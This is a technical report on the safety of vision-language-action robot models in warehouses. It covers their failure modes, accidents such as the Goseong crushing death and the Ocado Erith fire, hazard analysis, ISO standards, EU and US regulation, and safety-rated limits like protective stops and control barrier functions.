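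In the same paper, Chen, Hou and colleagues studied 45 trials in which the arm had already switched to another trained task. They compared the model's internal state with the states that ten trained instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the task that the arm had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions gave the right answer in 22. The internal state can therefore help an engineer explain which wrong task the model chose. The 34 out of 45 is not a failure rate, because the arm had switched tasks in all 45 trials.

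A picking cell cannot easily detect that its arm has picked the wrong item. If the arm takes a book instead of a phone case, the suction seal still holds and the book still reaches the tote, so the cell needs a separate check, such as a barcode scan, to catch the mistake. A classical cell needs the same check because its recognition software can also confuse two products.

### Why training permits the wrong choice

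Chen, Hou and colleagues explain the failure by comparing two ways to fit the demonstrations. Let ℓ be the instruction and s the scene. A policy that works as intended finds the named object r(ℓ) in the scene, so its movement depends on

g(s, r(ℓ)),

where g describes how that object appears in the scene. Another policy could simply select the most similar instruction from its training and carry out the movement that went with it. Its choice depends on

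k(ℓ) = arg minⱼ d(ℓ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓⱼ are the trained instructions and d measures how different two instructions are. If the phone case was always in the same corner during the demonstrations, both policies produce the right movement every time. The training error is equally low for both, so training has no reason to favour the one that looks for the phone case.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve this. When the team used four times as much of the original data, success with swapped objects or new tasks was at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. The model needs examples in which the same instruction requires different movements, and the images must show which movement is right. In one failed attempt, the team mirrored scenes from front to back, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on familiar tasks dropped from 94% to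 24%.

In tests on a real UR5e robot arm, a model trained on 400 demonstrations from one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions, while a model trained on 400 demonstrations from four layouts succeeded in 30. Processing matching examples from different layouts together in each training step raised this to 35. On familiar layouts, success fell from 40 out of 40 to 37.

The improved training helps only with differences that appear in the examples. In one set of simulated tasks, every instruction involved a bowl, but the position of the destination varied. After the improved training, the model wrongly used the old destination in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29, but it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. A warehouse that records its own demonstrations should vary both where an item lies and which item in the bin the operator asks for.

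Some published scores may make the problem look worse than it is. On another simulated benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, Yang and colleagues quote an official success rate of 0.8% for π₀.₅ when the task changes. After correcting how the benchmark delivers its instructions, Chen, Hou and colleagues reported results averaging about 26% for the same model. Other differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, but a tester should always confirm that the new instruction reaches the model.

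### Repeated attempts and growing errors

After a failed grasp, Vulcan Pick follows written retry rules, which an engineer can read and change. A simpler cell without a pressure sensor may carry an empty suction cup to the tote.

If a failed attempt by π₀ leaves the item where it was, the model's next input looks almost the same and doesn't show how many attempts came before. Trying again can work because the model's random starting noise may lead to a different movement. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, three in a row fail in only 6.4% of cases. But if the item is stuck behind an elastic band, every similar attempt will fail for the same reason, so software outside the model has to count the attempts and stop the retries.

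Errors can also build up within a single attempt. A small error puts the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added small errors to the movement commands of simulated robots. Errors of 2.5% of the maximum allowed value cut π₀'s success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% π₀ failed completely.

A simple calculation shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose a policy has a small probability ε of leaving familiar conditions at each of T steps, and can't recover afterwards. An error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

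ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 5 spoiled steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task. If the policy could recover after each error, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Real growth may be slower than this worst case. Chen, Hou and colleagues also tested π₀.₅ on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot must complete several tasks in a row. It completed the first task in 89.2% of sequences and all five in 57.6%. That is close to the 56.5% expected if each task had an independent 89.2% chance of success, so earlier tasks don't seem to have made later ones harder.

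Classical robots also accumulate errors, for example when an arm plans its whole movement from one image. Engineers can add another image between two stages and check the result against a written tolerance. With a learned policy, they can add demonstrations of recovery, as Siemens did, or train it with deliberate disturbances. Guo and colleagues trained a policy with such disturbances and tested it on a real FR5 arm under four kinds of disturbance. Its success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π₀'s with 25 demonstrations and 30 points higher with 100.

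### Failures look different from model to model

How a policy generates movements affects what its failures look like. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) recorded the commands of three policies in simulation. Gupta calls them VLAs, but they are much smaller than π₀ and don't use flow matching. VQ-BeT selects movements from a learned set of codes, and it failed with jerky, back-and-forth motions. Diffusion Policy turns noise into a movement step by step, and Gupta describes its failures as smooth but stalled. ACT outputs chunks of movement, and in 19 of 50 runs its motions looked normal but didn't achieve the task.

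Gupta then tested which measurements distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher value than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes.

| Measurement | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
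| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A speed limit may still reduce the harm from a collision, but for two of these policies, counting speed violations did not help detect when the task was going wrong. Frequent changes of direction were a better sign of trouble for all three. Gupta calculated each value over a whole run, so the scores don't show how early an alarm could sound.

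The evidence for Diffusion Policy's stalling is weak. Its 200 runs contained only 117 stalled steps, and the amount of stalling didn't predict failure. ACT also performed a different task from the other two policies, so some of the differences between the policies may come from the task.

Larger models also differ in their weaknesses. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs in simulation with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both completed 95% of the undisturbed tasks, but with disturbances they averaged 57.4% and 49.7%, respectively. AVA-VLA takes in the history of the task, but that alone did not make it robust. The test did not measure repeated grasps.

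Strong motion blur cut π₀.₅ to 0.5% of its normal success rate, while another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68%. Distracting text in the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.4% of its normal rate, while most of the other models kept over 60%. Blocking part of the camera's view sharply lowered every model's success rate, to an average of 32.7% of normal, which agrees with Li and colleagues' trial with a partly hidden camera image. Delayed commands also lowered the success rate of all seven models, to an average of 47.7% of normal.

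Engineers who know one model's typical failures can't assume its replacement will fail the same way, even if both score 95% under normal conditions.

### A person in the workspace

On 7 November 2023, a robot crushed a man to death at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and was checking whether the machine worked properly. The next day, police believed the sensor had mistaken him for a box, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, but that explanation is doubtful.

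An unnamed police official rejected the claim that the robot had mistaken the worker for a box, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). Security footage indicated that the man had approached the robot carrying a box, which the official said had probably triggered the movement. The head of the police investigation described the robot as a simple machine for putting boxes on pallets, without advanced AI. Police were looking into both human error and whether the machine was defective or badly designed, as The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023) also reports. No later official finding seems to be public.

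If the official is right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the robot followed its program, which had no response to a person holding the box. The robot's simplicity may have helped investigators reconstruct the accident, but it didn't protect the man. CBS News mentions another accident in South Korea that year, in which a robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car parts factory. Inspection and repair bring people close to machines they normally stay away from, so a safety assessment has to cover this work as well as normal picking.

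A VLA would not remove the danger, because its demonstrations may never have included a person. LIBERO-Plus added objects to the scene, not people, and several models carried on almost as successfully as before. Carrying on is useful when the new object is a stray can, but it could cause an injury when the object is a worker's hand. Both kinds of robot need a safety function that detects people independently of the program that picks the goods.

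### Stopping when unsure

Classical systems, like learned ones, can carry on when something is wrong, because they stop only if someone has written the right condition. Vulcan Pick cancels a pick when it finds no reachable grasp because its engineers foresaw that case and wrote a condition for it. Without a suitable condition, a cell whose camera has been knocked out of position keeps picking 3.5 cm off target, and recognition software may match an unlisted item to a listed product with high confidence.

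An automated system can also fail too quickly for a stop to prevent the damage. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, where robots move over a grid to collect goods. Three of the robots had collided, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) mentions reports of two robots and says the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or show whether the software should have detected a problem and stopped them.

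About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The fire took more than 13 hours to bring under control. Ocado reports that nobody was injured and that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. It credits this to its fire protection, much of it added after a 2019 safety review. The measures that limited the harm took effect after the robots had failed.

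The claim about learned systems fits policies trained only on successful demonstrations. The robot is always doing something in those demonstrations, so the policy never learns when to do nothing. When Yang and colleagues asked a simulated robot for objects that weren't there, it kept handling whatever was in the scene in practically every trial. They judged this by watching and didn't measure it.

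Even after training on 240 added episodes in which the correct response to an impossible request was to stay still, the robot moved in about 41% of the video frames. When the model was also trained to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the request, movement on impossible requests fell to practically zero, and the robot still completed all 20 possible tasks in the test.

The team also built a separate check that used the model's judgement to block the robot. It blocked 166 of 180 impossible requests and allowed all 20 possible tasks. An earlier version had also blocked every task that was possible. All its examples of impossible requests came from the same group of scenes, so it had learned to recognise those scenes instead of comparing them with the request. The team corrected this by adding possible requests in the same scenes. A site that tests such a check therefore has to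 count needless stops as well as missed ones.

These results come from one model in simulation, and they cover only one reason to stop, a missing object. The training did not teach the robot to stop for a moved camera or a hand in the bin.

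## Identifying the hazards and the rules that apply

A robot that doesn't reliably stop by itself needs safeguards around it. Engineers can identify which safeguards it needs through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a machine can cause harm. They can list the ways any request can go wrong, even though nobody can list every request that workers might make in plain language.

### One request and its hazards

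Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's research group at MIT, starts from the commands in a system instead of its parts. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if the system carried it out when it shouldn't, failed to carry it out, did so at the wrong time or place, or stopped too early. Suppose a worker says, "Move the full cage to packing," to a robot that, like Proteus, pulls nearly 400 kg:

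| Type of error | What could happen | Possible cause | Harm | Safeguard responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done when it should not be | The robot pulls the cage away while someone is reaching into it | The software takes "full" to mean "ready" | Injury | A check for people around the cage before starting, and a warning signal |
| Done when it should not be | The cage is too heavy for the robot's brakes | The recorded weight is wrong | Injury, damaged goods | A load sensor on the robot |
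| Not done | A worker gives up waiting and pushes the cage by hand | The request fails a check and nobody tells the worker | Strain injury | A message to the worker, and a powered tug for manual moves |
| Wrong place | The robot leaves the cage in front of a fire exit | The site map includes the exit in the packing area | Blocked exit | No-parking zones in the fleet manager, and regular inspections |
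| Wrong place | A cage of returned goods arrives at packing | Two cages are full and the model chooses the wrong one | Wrong shipments | A barcode scan before unloading |
| Wrong time | The cage arrives as a new shift is crossing the aisle | The scheduler has no data on shift changes | Injury | The protective stop, and a lower speed limit |
| Wrong time | Cages arrive faster than packers can empty them | The scheduler only tries to keep robots busy | Strain injury | A limit on deliveries per hour |
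| Stopped too early | The robot stops in a fire door, which can't close | The robot loses its connection | Fire spreads | A rule that robots enter the doorway only when the way out is clear, and a procedure for removing them |
| Stopped too early | The cage rolls down a ramp | The battery fails | Injury, damaged goods | A brake that engages without power |

The weight of the cage matters because a heavier load takes longer to stop. For a robot and load with total mass m, speed v and constant braking force F, the braking distance is

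d = mv² / 2F.

A 250 kg robot driving at 1 metre per second stops in 25 cm with a braking force of 500 newtons, but needs 65 cm when moving a 400 kg cage. If the software wrongly treats the cage as empty and shortens the scanner's range to 40 cm, the robot can detect a person and still hit them. The scanner's range should therefore allow for the heaviest permitted load, unless a sensor assessed for this purpose measures the weight.

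The analyst can cover unforeseen requests by assuming that the language model always chooses the worst cage and destination that the task format allows. If the brake and the protective stop still prevent an injury, the model's error rate doesn't affect that hazard. The same is true of blocked exits if the fleet manager prevents robots from parking at an exit, whatever the task. No such limit prevents wrong shipments, so the site has to measure how often the model picks the wrong cage and how many of those mistakes the barcode scan catches.

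Each kind of harm therefore needs its own test. A scan at the packing station does not protect people in the aisle, and a safety scanner can work correctly yet create another hazard by stopping the robot in front of a fire exit. A blocked exit may go unnoticed for months because it only hurts someone in an emergency, such as the fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse, so an accident record with no injuries is poor evidence that the exits stay clear.

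### Lifting and work pace

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. If they bring cages faster, packers may lift, bend and twist more often each hour, even though they walk less.

The most relevant peer-reviewed evidence is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, published in ILR Review. It compares injury records from Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Severe injuries were less common at the robotic sites, but less severe ones were more common. Both results would make sense if robots took over heavy work while people repeated the same movements at a faster pace. The comparison doesn't show that a foundation model would have the same effect, since these sites mostly used robots that carry shelves to people.

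Campaigners' figures are less useful for judging robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US trade unions, says Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56% of serious injuries (reported by Engadget). That is about twice as many serious injuries per worker as at other companies. But the figures combine Amazon's robotic and conventional sites, and the gap may come from differences in work targets, types of goods or how carefully companies record injuries.

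A site that introduces robots should therefore record strain injuries, lifts per hour and missed breaks at each workstation, before and after the change. Counting collisions alone would miss the kind of injury that seems to have increased.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when someone needs it:

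| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | About 1 year of continuous operation |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| PL e | Below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The standard's guidance bases the required level on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the danger. A loaded cage can crush someone, and people share its aisles all day. The result is PL d if they can usually see the robot coming and step aside, and PL e if they can't because they work with their backs to the aisle.

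In a large fleet, even rare failures add up. If 500 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 2.5 million hours in total. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, its protective stops would have an average of 2.5 dangerous failures a year. Most wouldn't injure anyone, because a person would also have to be in the robot's path before the fault is found.

A VLA fails far more often than such figures allow. At 60 picks an hour, a model with a 99.9% success rate would fail about once every 17 hours. Few of those failures would endanger anyone, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But if the model were the only thing keeping the arm away from a worker's hand, its developer would have to show that this protection fails less than once in a million hours.

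The hourly limits cover hardware breakdowns, and the standard controls software errors through rules on how engineers specify, write and test the program. A neural network can still fail to detect a hand when every component works and the code contains no mistakes. The standard has no formula for converting a network's test accuracy into a performance level.

Other standards apply these levels to particular machines, though none of them includes a test of whether a robot has understood a request. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers the industrial robot itself, and ISO 10218-2:2025 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the goods and the surrounding cell. A certificate for the arm under part 1 therefore doesn't show that a picking cell is safe. The 2025 edition also includes earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including mobile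 robots that carry or tow loads, and the areas where they drive. It requires PL d for detecting people.

Standards for AI in safety functions are much less developed. ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024, but it sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a machine against. A follow-up specification in several parts, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025. If a supplier cites it, an assessor should check which parts have since been published and which version the supplier used.

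### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must remove hazards through design where possible, protect people from those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training, so they cannot tell workers to stay clear of the cage instead of fitting a scanner.

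Several of its requirements apply directly to the cage example:

- If the operator can't see that the danger zone is empty, the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is inside. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave.
- A power cut or lost connection must not create a hazard or cause the machine to drop what it is holding.
- An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it.
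- Such a machine must carry out its safety functions itself, even when it receives remote orders.

If an autonomous mobile machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor's controls may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. A supplier that wants supervisors to assign jobs by chat should therefore keep that feature separate from these controls. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise strain and stress on operators, which includes avoiding a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that demands long concentration.

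Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying autonomy must also not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Physical stops and motor limits can keep a robot within its movement space, but keeping it to its task is harder. In experiments by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, real robots usually carried out a familiar task instead of the one requested. Whether a wrong pick breaks the rule depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. A wrong pick goes beyond "move the ordered item to the tote", but it is only a quality problem if the task is "move items from this bin to this tote". The broader wording is legitimate only if the risk assessment covers every item that could be in the bin.

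Manufacturers can normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has listed for this purpose, but the legal requirements apply even where no such standards exist. As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet listed any under the new Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Only draft chapters of the official guide are available, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions. In August 2026, the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation.

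### A VLA with or without a safety function

The Machinery Regulation applies to a VLA even when it performs no safety function, because the VLA is part of the machine's control system, and errors in that system must not lead to hazardous situations. Such a VLA does not usually require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. The manufacturer of an ordinary picking cell can carry out its own assessment.

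The difference depends on how the European Union defines a safety function. The function must serve a protective measure, and its failure must be able to increase the risk. A VLA that moves an arm towards a book can hurt someone, but moving the book is not a protective measure. If the risk assessment relies on the same model to slow down near a hand, the model performs a safety function, however it is marketed. An assessor can find such cases by removing every assumption that the model will behave well from the risk assessment and checking whether any estimated risk rises.

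A notified body must be involved when a safety function depends on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. This applies to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine, although the body assesses only the built-in system and not the rest of the machine. The body can examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check a single machine. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions made by software and keep them for a year.

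The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether this rule covers a network that stops learning before delivery. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* interprets the term broadly, so that a model with fixed parameters may count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. A longer post by Intertek (2025) explicitly includes models adapted from foundation models. Intertek is a certification company and stands to gain from wider testing requirements. The legal text somewhat supports a narrower reading, since it refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer that uses a frozen network to detect people should plan for assessment by a notified body, or avoid the problem by using a conventional safety scanner.

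The EU's AI Act used to add a separate set of duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of them for machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as training data, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

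The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, and its definition of a safety component is broader than the Machinery Regulation's. It excludes software used only for automation or convenience but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that could swing an arm into a worker might therefore be a safety component under the AI Act without performing a safety function under the Machinery Regulation. It probably still wouldn't be high-risk, because the product must also require third-party assessment, and most picking cells don't. This conclusion comes from reading the two laws together, and official guidance could change it.

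Critics say the change leaves workers with less protection until 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. However, the omnibus also delayed the AI Act's rules for other high-risk products to August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait even if it had stayed under the Act. The transfer also creates uncertainty, because nobody yet knows how closely the Commission's new requirements will follow the old ones.

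### Who is responsible, and when that changes

Several companies may contribute to one picking cell, and the law divides their duties by what each of them does:

| Company | Usual responsibility in the EU | When it takes on more |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the arm | Declares which requirements the arm meets and supplies assembly instructions | It sells a complete cell |
| Integrator | Assesses the whole cell, declares that it complies, attaches the CE mark and keeps the documents for at least 10 years | It also supplies the arm or model |
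| Supplier of the VLA | Provides the information that its contract requires | It sells the software separately as a safety component |
| Warehouse operator | Follows the instructions, maintains the cell and protects its workers | It builds a cell for its own use or substantially modifies one |

An operator that builds its own robots has the manufacturer's duties even if it never sells one. A warehouse that fine-tunes a VLA and connects it to a purchased arm could have the same duties. The integrator who assembles the cell should make sure the contract with the model's supplier covers known failures, version changes and the conditions in the training data. Without that information, the risk assessment will have gaps that the integrator is legally responsible for.

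A company that carries out a substantial modification also becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change, even a purely digital one, is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

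Replacing the picking software in a fenced cell with a VLA is probably not a substantial change if the fence and the safety-rated limits already protect people from every movement the arm can make. It probably is substantial if the operator also removes the fence and connects a new scanner to the safety controller. Altering a mobile robot to pull 600 kg cages is probably substantial too, if the robot then needs a counterweight to stay upright. A model update that the manufacturer planned for doesn't meet the definition, though it may still need retesting.

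Read literally, the definition of a substantial modification doesn't cover an unplanned update that makes the arm more dangerous if slowing the arm would solve the problem without a new guard or scanner. As an employer, the operator would still have to deal with the danger, so it shouldn't treat "not a substantial modification" as permission to run the new version.

### Duties in the United States

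In the US, federal workplace-safety law puts the duty mainly on the employer. Warehouse robots do not need federal approval before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A standard such as ISO 10218 can help show that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, even where the standard is voluntary.

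More specific OSHA rules cover several of the hazards in the cage example. Employers have to guard dangerous moving parts (29 CFR 1910.212) and keep exit routes clear, even of temporary equipment (1910.37). During servicing and maintenance, they have to cut off a machine's energy and prevent anyone from switching it back on (1910.147). This last rule matters for robots that take spoken requests, because a colleague across the building could ask a robot to fetch a cage while a technician is working on it.

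OSHA has no general standard for lifting or work pace, so it relies on employers' broad duty to prevent recognised hazards. Some states go further, including California, whose warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, bars employers from setting targets that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules. If the delivery rate set by fleet-management software effectively creates a quota for workers, the employer should check it against the law as it would a quota set by a human manager.

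## Bounding the robot's behaviour with checks outside the model

Nobody has shown that a VLA fails rarely enough to be a worker's only protection from a moving arm. Engineers can instead let the model propose movements and use simpler, separately assessed components to limit what the arm carries out. The model may still mistake a hand for a phone case, but it can't move the arm faster or further than those components allow.

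External limits work only if every command has to pass through them. In a picking cell, the vision-language-action (VLA) model sends its action chunks to the robot's motion controller, while a separate safety controller can brake the motors whatever a chunk contains. The VLA's software should have no access to the safety controller's settings, and the stop signal should not pass through the VLA's computer. A chunk from π₀ lasts one second, so if the arm finished its chunk before stopping, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could come 1.6 metres closer.

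### Stops, limits and a fallback controller

In the current standard for complete robot cells, ISO 10218-2, ISO (2025) sets separate requirements for stopping, for speed limits, for the space in which a robot may move, and for contact between robots and people. The usual limits work like this:

| Limit | What it measures | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Whether a scanner or light curtain detects something in a set zone | Brakes the arm and keeps it still | A large enough zone, and a sensor that can detect the person |
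| Speed limit | The speed of the joints and the tool | Stops the arm if it goes too fast | The correct tool length in the settings |
| Workspace limit | The angles of the joints | Stops the arm at a virtual boundary | Enough room to brake beyond the boundary |
| Force limit | Motor current or the load on the joints | Stops the arm on contact | A low speed, and no sharp edges on the tool or the goods |

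These limits count as protection only if they are safety-rated, with a performance level that matches the possible injury. Many robots also have ordinary software limits on speed and workspace, which may look similar on the operator's screen. An assessor should therefore check which kind the risk assessment relies on.

A workspace limit has to allow for braking. Suppose an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second, the safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs 0.25 metres to brake. It will travel another 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 metres after it crosses the boundary. The boundary therefore has to be at least 0.40 metres inside the fence, which reduces the space for picking.

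Force limits allow contact but keep it gentle enough to avoid injury. The permitted force and pressure depend on the part of the body, so an arm that could touch someone's face has to move more slowly than one that could only touch a hand (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*). The paper also notes that most robots for heavy loads lack the sensors for this kind of protection. In a warehouse, the shape of the goods also affects the pressure. A force of 100 N spread over 10 cm² gives 10 N/cm², but the same force through a 0.5 cm² box corner gives 200 N/cm². A VLA that picks the wrong item can therefore make a contact more harmful even if the arm stays below its force limit.

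When the model's next movement would break a rule, the system can stop the arm or hand control to a fallback controller, which is a conventional program. If the arm is deep inside a bin, for example, the fallback might lift it straight out while keeping hold of the book. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still bring the arm to a safe position afterwards. If not, the fallback takes over before the arm carries out the action.

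Engineers also have to decide when the model gets control back. If it does so as soon as the arm is back inside the limits, control may switch back and forth several times a second. As in any handover to a VLA, the fallback should first return the arm to a pose from the demonstrations. A program that plans this retreat is often too complex to be safety-rated, so the scanners and speed limits still have to work if it fails.

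### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop is only useful if it starts early enough. The required distance follows from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that has largely become part of ISO 10218-2. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

For an arm near a person, the calculation might look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
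|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks before the arm is still | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.15 m |
| Sₛ | How far the arm moves while braking | Measured on the robot | 0.25 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, plus errors in locating the person and the robot | Fixed allowances | 0.20 m |
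| S | Required distance | | 1.24 m |

The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from the standard, and the other values are illustrative. The person's movement accounts for just over half of the total, so a short stopping time matters a lot. *Safe physical HRI* used the same reaction time for a real robot but a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, which raises the person's share from 0.64 to 0.85 metres. The robot's own position error is typically about 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, so it hardly matters.

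None of these terms describes what the model does. The site can replace the VLA with a newer version, or with one that makes twice as many mistakes, and 1.24 metres will still be enough. This holds only while a safety-rated limit holds the arm to 1.5 metres per second, because otherwise the model would determine one of the numbers in the formula. The stopping values must also come from the worst case, usually with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended. If a new model allows the site to pick heavier goods, someone has to measure the stopping values again.

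The guarantee also depends on stopping the robot without a learned policy. Humanoid robots, which some companies want to use in warehouses, don't meet this condition. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The study therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance, based on the longest stopping time it measured, and does not call that bound certified. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain meant to protect people from it, so the calculation must include both its speed and the person's.

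A slower arm needs less space. At 0.5 metres per second and with the same braking force, the example arm would stop in 0.1 seconds after travelling about 3 cm, so the required distance drops to 0.60 metres. Many cells therefore slow the arm when someone enters an outer warning zone and stop it when they enter an inner protective zone.

Enlarging the protective zone can raise or lower a cell's productivity. A large zone lets the arm move fast but stops it whenever someone walks past, while a small zone causes fewer stops but requires a slower arm or harder braking. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used a camera and a learned model to record where people walked near two working factory cells over several shifts. Software then replayed these paths with different zone sizes and chose the size that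 lost the least total time to stops and slow movement. In one cell, this reduced the separation distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, although confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing all the data.

The camera in that project had no connection to the stopping system. It only produced a suggestion, which a safety engineer reviewed and tested like any other change. If the learned model had missed half the passers-by, the zone might have been worse for productivity, but it would still have met the formula. The two companies allowed the camera into their cells only on these terms. Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part, partly because changing an approved safety concept means repeating the risk assessment.

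Bricher and Müller used deep learning to locate people and adjust the arm's speed directly. Cycle times fell by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They stress that their system is a feasibility study and is not certified. Its reaction time must include taking the image, running the network, calculating the distance and slowing the arm. The delay is longest when someone appears just after the camera has taken an image, because most of these steps then have to run twice. The formula can allow for that delay, but it has no term for the network failing to detect the person.

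### Correcting a movement instead of stopping it

A protective stop interrupts the work even when a small correction would be enough. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number h that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the limit, such as the distance between the tool and an obstacle. At every step, a filter looks for the action u that is closest to the model's proposal, u_model, and still meets a condition on how fast h may fall:

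minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose the tool is 0.3 metres from a box and α is 2 per second. Then h may fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. If the model proposes approaching the box at 1.0 metre per second, the filter reduces this to 0.6. If the proposal also moves the tool sideways at 0.4 metres per second, the filter leaves that part unchanged, because changing it would only take the action further from the model's proposal.

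At a distance of 0.1 metres, the tool may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. As long as the condition holds, the distance after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. In the example, about 4 cm would be left after one second.

This calculation assumes that the arm can reach the corrected speed immediately, which a real arm can't do. With a higher α, the filter intervenes later and the arm has to brake harder. At α = 10 per second, an arm approaching at 1.0 metre per second would get no correction until it was 10 cm away, and would then have to brake at 10 metres per second squared. The arm in the separation example brakes at about half that rate. Engineers therefore have to choose α to suit the robot's brakes, or include its braking limits in the condition.

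People make the problem harder because they move. If a person 0.3 metres away walks towards the tool at 1.6 metres per second, the condition with α = 2 holds only if the arm retreats at 1.0 metre per second or faster. If a shelf is behind the arm, there may be no permitted action, and the cell needs another response. Barrier functions are therefore better suited to protecting goods and equipment than to replacing the scanner.

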